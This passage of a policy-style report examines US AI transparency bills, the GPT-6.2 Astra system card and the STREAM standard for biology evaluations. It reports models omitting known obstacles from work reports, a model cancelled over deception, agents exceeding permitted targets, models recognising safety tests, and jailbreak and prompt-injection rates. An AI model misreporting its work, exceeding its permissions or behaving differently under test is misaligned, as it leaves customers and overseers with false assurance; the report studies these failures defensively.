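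If Trahan's office is right, Californians would lose their training-data summaries for three years and get no federal equivalent. The draft proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write a pilot template for documenting models and their data. But the only suggested field about training data is its cutoff date, and the section doesn't require developers to fill in the template.

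### Arguments over cost, uniformity and format

In remarks quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird, Beyer said that the disclosures required by H.R. 8094 would help people decide whether to trust a model for a particular purpose, and that hidden biases or misleading results could lead to rejected loan applications or faulty medical decisions. Such harms are a good reason to ask about ordinary limitations, because a model can wrongly reject thousands of loan applicants without posing a catastrophic risk.

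Obernolte and the other sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national rules in place of differing state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The case for uniformity is stronger for audits, on which the states differ, than for transparency reports, since a company can already write one report for all three states.

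Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the Great American draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. Both criticisms apply especially to AB 2013, which the draft would preempt without replacing. NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the effort but worried that the draft's audits and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. NetChoice would presumably object more strongly to H.R. 8094, which does not list trade secrets as a reason for redaction.

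Cost is a reasonable concern for smaller firms. H.R. 8094 would give small and new businesses sample guidance, a template, meetings with a technical adviser and one three-month period without penalties. A company that can pay for a training run of more than 10^26 operations can probably afford to run some benchmarks and describe its data. The burden would be heavier for a start-up whose app suddenly reached 10 million users, or one that fell under the vague test for risky abilities. A shorter form for companies below a revenue threshold would help these start-ups without excusing the largest developers.

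Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The bill would require published safety frameworks and compliance audits only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years. But it would require a transparency report from every frontier developer, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. Larkspur would have fewer questions to answer than under H.R. 8094, but it could face these penalties for ignoring them. The Great American draft would exempt developers with annual revenue of $50 million or less from the report.

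A format chosen now could also become outdated. H.R. 8094 would make the Commission review its regulations every year, which helps, but the eight subjects would stay in the statute until Congress changed them. The reference to public benchmarks looks the most vulnerable to this. A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the top, and a high score means little if the questions have leaked into the training data. The Commission could require companies to explain why they chose each benchmark and what it does not measure.

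### Status in December 2026

None of the three proposals is law. H.R. 8094 went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day it was introduced, and Alston & Bird thought it unlikely to pass unchanged. The FRONTIER Act is also a bill, and the Great American AI Act is a discussion draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

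## Intended uses and capability limits in the GPT-6.2 Astra system card

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026. Both can work as agents that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, opening files and running programs, and then report what they did. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the same day as its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reviews the card's main findings and quotes its danger ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the September card for the previous Astra model, explains the company's top cyber rating in plain language and includes several warnings about how to read the card's scores.

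### What OpenAI made the model for

In the launch post, OpenAI introduces Astra as its "new frontier model for your hardest projects" and Sol as its model for "everyday work". A customer can use these descriptions to choose between the two, especially alongside the prices. Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Sol costs $2 and $10 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

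The phrases help little with any other decision. A law firm can't tell from them whether reviewing a lease counts as a hard project. No experiment could show that "hardest projects" is wrong, and any company could say the same of its most expensive model. A phrase this short would probably still satisfy the intended-uses item in California's SB 53.

OpenAI is more specific about what it thinks the model does well. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarizes its claims, which cover slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow a user's template, cleaner code, and scientific and legal work. OpenAI also believes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the best model in the world for scientists, and cites a score 9 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks. That figure is of some use to a laboratory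 choosing between the two models, but it doesn't show which kinds of analysis GPT-6.2 Astra gets wrong.

OpenAI gave more concrete examples when it launched the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows the model filling in a US tax return, updating customer records, formatting a legal document and searching for a pediatrician. The examples illustrate the kind of work OpenAI has in mind, but a demonstration of one completed tax return doesn't show how often the model would make mistakes on others.

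The same post comes closer with its results on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that involve operating a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI rightly presents this as an advance, but the newer model still fell more than 27 points short of full marks, which matters to a company that wants an agent to update its customer records unattended.

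An intended-use entry that passed all three questions from the start of this subject (can a reader act on it, could someone show it to be false, would it fit any model) might look like this invented one:

> We built this model to draft and revise contracts that a lawyer will then review. We tested it on 400 commercial leases in English, and it missed a break clause in 9 of them. We have not tested it on leases in other languages.

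A firm with Polish leases would know to run its own trial first. The entry would also do OpenAI little commercial harm, since it describes the tests but not how OpenAI trained the model.

### Restrictions that customers will meet

Technical restrictions are the easiest kind to publish well. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in a software directory, gives several:

- The model takes text and images and answers in text. It does not support audio or video.
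- It can take in up to 922,000 tokens and produce up to 128,000 in one answer.
- Its knowledge stops at May 18, 2026.
- Customers cannot fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own examples.

A developer planning a telephone assistant can rule out using the model alone because it does not accept audio, which anyone can check by sending it a recording. A tax adviser learns that the model will not know about rules published after May 18 unless someone supplies them. Companies have almost no reason to be vague about these limits, because customers would discover them within a day.

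The software accepts up to 922,000 tokens, but this limit doesn't show whether the model overlooks things in the middle of a document that long. A customer who uploads one needs to know that too.

Restrictions on behaviour are harder to describe precisely. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed the point at which both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). He credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and adds that the change only partly fixed the problem. Given this disclosure, a security consultant can check whether the new models still answer legitimate questions that the old one did, and a business that offers the model to the public has a reason to add its own filter.

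The restrictions can also differ between customers. According to the September card, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom its systems flag as potentially high risk. The model also applies stricter rules to anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18, and OpenAI trained it not to engage in romantic roleplay with them. A school could test the roleplay rule, but the rule about flagged users is much harder for an outsider to check, because a researcher who gets a refusal can't easily tell whether every customer would get it too.

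### Reports that leave out what went wrong

The GPT-6.2 card's most useful statement of a weakness is about how the models report on their own work. In most alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour such as cheating or exceeding instructions, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", in the wording Mowshowitz gives. In the launch post, OpenAI attributes this finding to two tests and writes that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The card covers the subject in a separate section titled "Blocker Deception".

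OpenAI had reason to look hard for this sort of behaviour. In September it cancelled the release of an intermediate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over deceptive behaviour, according to a *New York Times* story cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

The word "known" matters because it means the model ran into the obstacle and then left it out of its report. Suppose a company asks an agent to check twelve monthly bank statements against its accounts, and the August file is missing. The agent checks the other eleven and reports that it compared the statements with the accounts and found no discrepancies. A manager will probably sign off on the report. Rechecking the agent's sums could catch an arithmetic error, but it wouldn't reveal that the August statement was never checked.

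A business that knows about this weakness can do several things:

- Give the agent a list of the files it should use, and have ordinary software check that it opened every one.
- Require each report to include a section on missing files, failed steps and checks that the agent skipped.
- Compare the report with the log of the agent's actions, which will usually show an attempt to open a file that wasn't there.
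- Hide a file on purpose in a batch of trial jobs and count how many reports mention it.

The second measure resembles OpenAI's remedy, since Codex also relies on instructions. But OpenAI's finding covers only its own coding product, so a company using the model for accounts may not see the same improvement. The company can check this with the fourth measure. If the model mentions the hidden file in all 50 trials, that is encouraging, but the true rate of omission could still be as high as about 6%, because at that rate 50 clean reports in a row would happen about one time in twenty. A company that needs more assurance has to run more trials or keep a person checking.

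The finding also affects decisions about upgrades. A business that already runs GPT-6 Astra overnight and trusts its reports has a specific reason to repeat its trials before switching to a newer, cheaper model.

This statement passes all three questions, but "more likely" gives the direction of the change without its size. A rise from 1% of reports to 2% might call for an occasional spot check, while a rise from 10% to 30% would rule out unattended work for many customers. The overview should give both rates, because it is the part of the card that most people read.

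By contrast, a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is candid for a launch day but too vague for customers to plan around. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI has "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". Mowshowitz's own complaint is more specific. He finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an automated grader will rate highly. That could help explain the omissions, since a grader may give a higher rating to a report that mentions no problems, but this is a guess and not OpenAI's explanation.

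Mowshowitz also doubts that unchanged scores on the other alignment tests are good news. He argues that models are getting better at recognising tests, so the same score may now hide more misbehaviour. If he is right, the omission rates in OpenAI's tests could understate the rates in ordinary use.

### How an outsider could check the cyber rating

The card also rates the models for dangerous abilities, using the levels set in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Mowshowitz quotes the following ratings.

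| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biological and chemical | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

"Critical" means little to someone who hasn't read the framework, but OpenAI explains it in plain language in the September card. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find previously unknown security holes and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-defended systems without human direction. An outside tester could contradict that description by giving the model a well-defended system and watching it fail.

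Suppose an outside laboratory builds a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The laboratory protects the network well and plants no weakness for the model to find. If the model broke in unaided on every attempt, while an older model always failed, the result would support a Critical rating.

A reader would still need to know the conditions of such a test:

- Whether the model's safeguards were on. With them off, the test measures underlying ability and does not show that an ordinary customer could get the released product to do the same.
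- Whether anyone was defending the network. A company whose staff watch for intruders might notice an attack and respond.
- How much access the model had at the start. A model that begins with an employee's password has an easier job than one that begins outside the network.

Sol's self-improvement rating is probably the one in the table that most needs an outside check. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate when it rates a model Critical, because it then takes on extra safeguards and scrutiny. (The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned safeguards that a cyber rating was supposed to trigger.) A rating below a threshold is more convenient for the company, and its reliability depends on how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out.

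For someone responsible for a real network, the cost of each attack may be the most important number a tester could publish. An attack that costs thousands of dollars is worth trying only against valuable targets. If the cost fell far enough, anyone who obtained such a model without its safeguards would find many small companies worth attacking.

### Why a best score says little about limits

OpenAI's launch posts consist largely of high scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A score of 100% means the benchmark has become too easy to reveal where the model fails.

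A score slightly below 100% can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether the model answers the same question correctly every time. Testers can check this by asking each question repeatedly and varying its wording.

Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly. If it always fails the same 3%, it will still answer 97% of them correctly five times in a row. If its mistakes fall at random across all the questions, that figure would drop to about 86% on average (0.97⁵). A developer that repeated its tests could tell customers which pattern is closer to the truth.

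A model with a single-try score of 97% might always fail on the same few invoices, such as those with handwritten totals, or it might fail unpredictably on many kinds. If it always fails on the same few, the company can learn to recognise them and send them to a clerk. If its failures are unpredictable, the clerk has to check every invoice, or the company has to accept some errors.

A list in the system card of the kinds of question the model answers inconsistently would be more useful to a customer than another high score, because it would show where to expect mistakes.

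OpenAI already measures consistency when it tests safeguards. In one of the jailbreak tests in the September card, an automated attacker gets several attempts, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. OpenAI uses this stricter rule because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The same reasoning applies to a hospital or an accounts department, where one bad answer among many good ones can do real harm.

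Failure rates are also easier to use than success rates. The September card reports that GPT-6 Astra raised resistance to indirect prompt injection from 96.23% to 99.79%. In these attacks, someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The share of attacks that worked fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480, a drop that is harder to see in the resistance figures. If real attacks resembled the test, a business whose agent met a thousand of them could expect about two to succeed instead of 38, and could use that estimate to decide whether to let the agent make payments.

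Comparisons with competitors have a similar weakness, because they show a buyer only which model did better, and both might still be unreliable at the buyer's own task. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. It adds, as Newsroom America notes, that Fable's results leave out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used, which is a useful caveat for anyone comparing prices and scores.

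### Comparisons and caveats in the September card

Most headline claims in the GPT-6 Astra card are also comparisons. OpenAI describes the model as more robust than its predecessors, better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and safer in high-risk scenarios. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such claims help existing customers decide whether to upgrade, but new customers would need to know how many flags there were.

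OpenAI says it prefers comparisons partly because it builds many of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. This is a sensible way to design a test, and by disclosing it, OpenAI keeps readers from treating the scores as everyday failure rates. But readers still don't know the everyday failure rate, which OpenAI could estimate from a random sample of real conversations and publish beside the results of the harder test.

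The September card does better in its change log. On September 22, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after finding that it had misconfigured the test. A clinic that had relied on the earlier results could see that it needed to review the corrected ones. On September 9, OpenAI expanded its account of the alignment tests' limits, noting that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

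That caveat applies to one of the launch post's most striking results. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. The test was informed by a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The improvement is large, but a model that never fails in one test could still fail elsewhere.

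OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate web page, has the same seven main points as the overview in the system card but leaves out a warning. In the card, the paragraph claiming better alignment ends by directing readers to the limitations of the tests, including the problem of models that recognise when someone is testing them. The web page omits that sentence. OpenAI may have updated one page and forgotten the other, but the readers least likely to open the full card still get the claim without its main qualification.

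### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

One company's cards can't show whether these habits are typical. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of whether they disclose particular pieces of information. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which used new indicators and covered companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

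Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models after release and the effects of that use. Without figures on actual use, readers cannot tell whether customers mostly ask for medical advice from a model that its developer says is intended for professional work.

The large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead. OpenAI's system cards fit that pattern, since they contain a great deal of information but omit some of the numbers a customer would want first. The 2025 scores predate the GPT-6 models, though, and the index measures disclosure in general, so a high score would not guarantee that a hospital could find the failure rate it needs.

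### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI can enforce its statements about intended use because the model runs on computers it controls. It monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever an outside customer uses it with tools, applies stricter refusals to users it has flagged, and uses separate software to look for harmful requests. It can also close accounts.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of this. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, without the developer's monitoring or filters, and can train it further until it stops refusing. A statement such as "not intended for cyberattacks" will not prevent that use. A licence may still forbid some uses, but the developer would have to find out about a violation and then go to court.

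The statement is still somewhat useful to honest users. A hospital that reads "we did not design this model for clinical notes" can follow that advice whether it runs the model on its own computers or the developer's. For these readers, the statement works like the warning labels Mitchell and colleagues had in mind in 2018, so developers of downloadable models should still write it carefully.

For dangerous uses, the system card of a downloadable model has to rely on what the model is able to do. OpenAI ran its September safety benchmarks on the model without the surrounding safeguards, which gives a deliberately cautious picture of a product that normally has them. For a downloadable model, the same test would be much closer to measuring what people receive. It would still overstate the model's safety if it left in place the model's own refusals, which users may be able to remove. The developer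 should therefore also report what the model can do after a capable team has spent a stated amount of time and money trying to remove them.

The timing of these tests also matters more for downloadable models. If OpenAI discovers a dangerous ability in Astra next month, it can tighten the model's refusals for every customer and note it in the change log. The developer of a downloadable model can correct the card but can't recall the copies, so it needs to finish these tests before publishing the weights.

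## Reporting chemical and biological evaluations: the STREAM standard

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical danger. To judge the rating, a reader needs to know what the testers asked the model to do, how well it did, and what result would have led to a different rating. STREAM, a standard that eight researchers published in August 2025, lists the details a developer should report. It covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, but most of its criteria would also suit tests of cyberattack capability.

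### From a test score to a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a particular person could do with a model's help, or what the model itself could do, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies explains in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. In chemistry and biology, the main concern is usually a novice.

Testers have several ways to measure this. They may use a benchmark, such as a set of failed virology experiments in which the model must find the mistake. In red-teaming, experts question the model freely and look for dangerous answers. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a difficult task with and without the model's help. Nobody makes a weapon in these tests, so the results are always indirect evidence.

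The developer then compares the evidence with the thresholds in its safety framework. If the model has reached one, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on what the model will answer. The developer can also act before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI said in its 2025 system card for *ChatGPT agent*, an earlier product, that it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

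Test results can also lead a developer to change a model before release. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one class of hazardous request when OpenAI's separate filters were off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the same test.

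### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria in six groups. Eight researchers wrote it, including staff of SecureBio, the evaluation group METR, the research organisation GovAI and Stanford University, and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Meeting the minimum version of a criterion earns half a point, and meeting the fuller version earns one point.

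| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test bears on, the scores that would count for or against it, and a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote and checked the answer key, and how graders worked |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and computing time allowed |
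| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, time spent considering the results, and disagreements |

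STREAM includes criteria on threat relevance because a high score in biology may have little to do with weapons. One of its sample passages describes the threat as a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A biosecurity expert who knows that can judge whether a quiz on laboratory mistakes is a sensible test. If the developer also states in advance which scores would be worrying, it can't decide what the scores mean after seeing them.

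How a test is built and graded affects how hard it is. Multiple-choice options can hint at the right answer, and a rigid marking scheme can make a capable model look weak. An AI model used as a grader may favour answers from its own model family.

Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do. A model may score much higher if testers give it tools, more time or several attempts. As with cyber tests, readers also need to know whether safeguards were on, since refusals can hide an ability.

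McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to usually be the most informative performance figures. The average describes typical behaviour, and the maximum matters because a single dangerous answer may be enough to do harm.

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without a comparison, and human experts usually provide the most informative one. The report should give the number of experts, their qualifications, the time they had and the resources they could use. Tired or badly paid experts may do poorly, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. If the report compares a model only with its predecessors, each release can look like a small step even as the absolute level of capability becomes worrying.

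The interpretation criteria are meant to show how the developer got from the scores to its decision. The developer should say what evidence would have led to a higher risk rating and whether it had registered that rule with anyone beforehand. It should also disclose how long its safety team had to consider the results, since a rushed team is more likely to miss something.

All of this has to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a company could get a high mark by fully describing a poor test, but outside experts could then see that the test was poor.

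In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department, ISED, similarly advises evaluators to state an evaluation's purpose and document its metrics, datasets and procedures.

### How three company reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM, and were among the most detailed at the time.

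OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one o3 benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any benchmark, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. In the overall comparison, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one company, so each company could have improved a good deal by copying the others. No company met the other seven. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the specific results that would have changed its conclusion.

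These omissions could mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed that recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier version might have reached its ceiling, so equal scores might not mean equal ability.

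Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published studies, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge but showed no examples, even redacted ones, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan a series of steps.

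Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledged that others might score some items differently, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. A bigger limitation is that the assessments are dated, as they covered only three reports, all from 2025. McCaslin and colleagues called STREAM "version 1" and planned to update it, but they don't appear to have published a second version by December 2026.

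### A score of 60% on 50 questions

Suppose that Larkspur, the invented company from the section on California's law, tests its Heron 3 model on 50 questions about failed virology experiments. Heron 3 answers 30 correctly, and Larkspur publishes this summary:

> Heron 3's knowledge of virology is comparable to that of human experts.

The experts averaged 55%, so the sentence sounds fair. But 50 questions are a small sample of those that Larkspur could have asked, and a different 50 might have produced quite a different score. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 6.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side, from roughly 46% to 74%. (If testers repeated the exercise many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the model's true score.)

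Heron 3 could therefore be anywhere from nine points worse than the experts to nineteen points better. The test was too small to show which did better, but "comparable" suggests that Larkspur found their scores to be close.

The margin shrinks slowly as a test grows, so Larkspur would need about 370 questions to get it down to 5 points. Running the same 50 questions ten times would not replace a larger test, because it would show how consistently Heron 3 answers those questions but not how it would do on others. An analyst who treated the resulting 500 answers as answers to 500 different questions would get an interval of about 56% to 64%, which seems to put Heron 3 just above the experts. Readers therefore need both the number of questions and the number of runs.

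A useful summary might look like this:

> Heron 3 answered 30 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly (60%, 95% interval 46% to 74%). Twelve virologists with doctorates, who had eight hours and could use the internet but not AI, averaged 55%. The test is too small to show whether the model is better or worse than the virologists. We tested a copy of the released model that we had trained not to refuse, with web search and one attempt per question. Before testing, we told an outside laboratory that we would rule out expert-level ability only if the whole interval fell below the experts' average. It did not, so we are applying our stricter safeguards.

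A researcher can work out from this that Larkspur would have ruled out expert-level ability only if Heron 3 had answered 20 or fewer questions correctly. An official can see that Larkspur treated an unclear result as a reason for caution, which the original sentence did not show.

Some developers already publish sample sizes. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6.2 could predict the outcome of biology experiments, and disclosed that the test used 21 unpublished results from seven academics (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Readers can therefore see that the test supports only a rough conclusion, and OpenAI calls it exploratory. The system card also lists the biology tests that OpenAI used for the High and Critical ratings separately from "additional informational assessments", so readers know which results to examine first.

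### Publishing results without publishing hazards

Larkspur's longer summary doesn't name a pathogen or describe a technique. Some details of a real test would be information hazards, meaning publishing them could help someone cause harm. A report can also be an attention hazard if it alerts people to a kind of misuse they had not considered.

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the details by audience.

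| Audience | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, harmless sample questions, main results and limitations |
| Trusted experts, including government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and ways of enhancing the model's abilities |
| The developer and others responsible for safeguards | Specific vulnerabilities, training data used to improve biology scores, and private datasets |

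Publishing sample sizes, expert baselines, testers' names and a general statement of what result would have changed the decision carries little risk. SecureBio's published findings on GPT-6.2 Astra contain most of this. The first version SecureBio tested scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times and left refused questions out of the score. It also disclosed that it received access on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before release. Readers learn much more about an evaluator's involvement from dates like these than from Larkspur's statement that "an outside evaluator tested the model".

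Hazardous questions and their answers should stay private, since a good answer might serve as instructions. Publishing them can also invalidate the test if they end up in training data. SecureBio withholds the solutions and scoring details of its private tests even from the companies whose models it examines. It gives them only overall statistics so that they can't train for particular tasks.

A developer can usually still show what kind of question it asked. STREAM gives a sample question with the pathogen and about a thousand words of the answer blanked out, and lists its difficulty as 54th percentile. An expert can see that the task requires a long, technical plan without learning how to carry it out.

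How much a developer should disclose may depend on the result. The Frontier Model Forum favors normally publishing the main findings, but not a finding that exposes an exploitable weakness the developer hasn't yet fixed. It also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability. That seems right, because such claims most need checking and evidence that a model failed usually reveals less sensitive information.

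Experts disagree most about elicitation. The Forum recommends sharing the details only with trusted experts, though it accepts that a developer might publish the hours spent or the general approach. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to publish a list of methods. If details are too sensitive to publish, a developer can share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The statement should describe what the body examined, because without that it is little better than the developer's own assurance.

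The Forum represents the developers, and its tiers protect commercial information as well as dangerous knowledge. Companies can have good reasons to withhold both, but a report should make clear which reason applies. A biosecurity expert might accept the omission of a prompt that could help attackers, but object if the company left it out only to keep it from competitors.

### Whether the model recognised the test

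Models that recognise tests can distort biology results as well as alignment scores. A model might hold back, so its score understates what it can do, or refuse more firmly than it would with a real user, so its safeguards look stronger than they are. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) summarises an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which found that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use, making the tests less reliable. Mowshowitz reports that, according to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

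Recognising a test doesn't necessarily spoil the result. A multiple-choice question about virology looks like a test to anyone, and a model may answer it as well as it can. Readers need to know how the testers looked for signs of recognition, how often they found them, and whether the model did differently in those cases. Larkspur could add:

> In 12 of 50 transcripts, the model wrote that it might be in a test. Leaving those transcripts out raises its score from 60% to 61%.

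This is mildly reassuring, but a model could recognise a test without writing that it had. Larkspur could learn more by rewriting some questions to look like ordinary requests and comparing the results. STREAM has no criterion for this, and an update should add one.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards*, a proposal from June 2026, does include models' awareness of being tested among the subjects that evaluators should cover. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) drew up the framework from 52 papers and a series of interviews, then built a public tool that gathers existing results and shows what is missing from each. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from all areas of AI, not only biology.

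For each result, the tool shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with other scores. It also traces a headline figure to the exact test used, because a claim that a model scored 99.4% on "MATH", for example, might refer to one part of a 500-question version. Researchers and policymakers get different views of the same record.

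Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A missing setting doesn't make a score wrong, and the developer may have published the setting somewhere the tool didn't search. But the disagreements suggest that a single company's score is often an unreliable basis for a decision.

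The tool takes most of its information from existing databases, so developers don't have to fill in another long form. It is less suited to private tests of dangerous abilities because many fields would be blank. EvalEval's guide *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". That is fair for a missing sample size, but when a developer withholds a hazardous question for safety, the card should also show that reason and whether anyone independent has seen the question.

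### Objections to detailed reporting

Companies write model reports under heavy time pressure, and completing up to 28 criteria could take safety staff away from testing. McCaslin and colleagues found that many criteria take only a few sentences, and they supply a three-page template to limit the work. A developer describes shared methods once in the template, and an outside tester can fill in the parts it knows best.

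The human baseline is probably the most expensive item. In STREAM's illustrative example, 15 experts each work up to eight hours at $200 an hour, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. That is a small sum for a company training frontier models. A smaller developer could explain that it can't afford a baseline and show instead that its model scores below a more capable one.

Another worry is that an interval can make a score look more precise than it is. An interval of 46% to 74% reflects only the chance involved in which questions the testers chose. It doesn't account for a faulty answer key or poor elicitation, which can matter more. In an invented results table in STREAM, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, more time and the best of five attempts. The gap is about three times the margin of error on either score. This is a good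 reason to publish both results and say what the interval leaves out. Omitting the interval would be worse, because a score of 60% on its own looks even more precise.

McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. A report that met 24 criteria could give the false impression that its model is safer than one whose report met 12.

Benchmarks may also fail to predict harm, because someone with correct answers would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. McCaslin and colleagues largely accept this. In their view, a high score only suggests that a model might have the dangerous ability, but a poor result on an easy test is good evidence that it doesn't, provided the testers made a serious effort to draw out its abilities.

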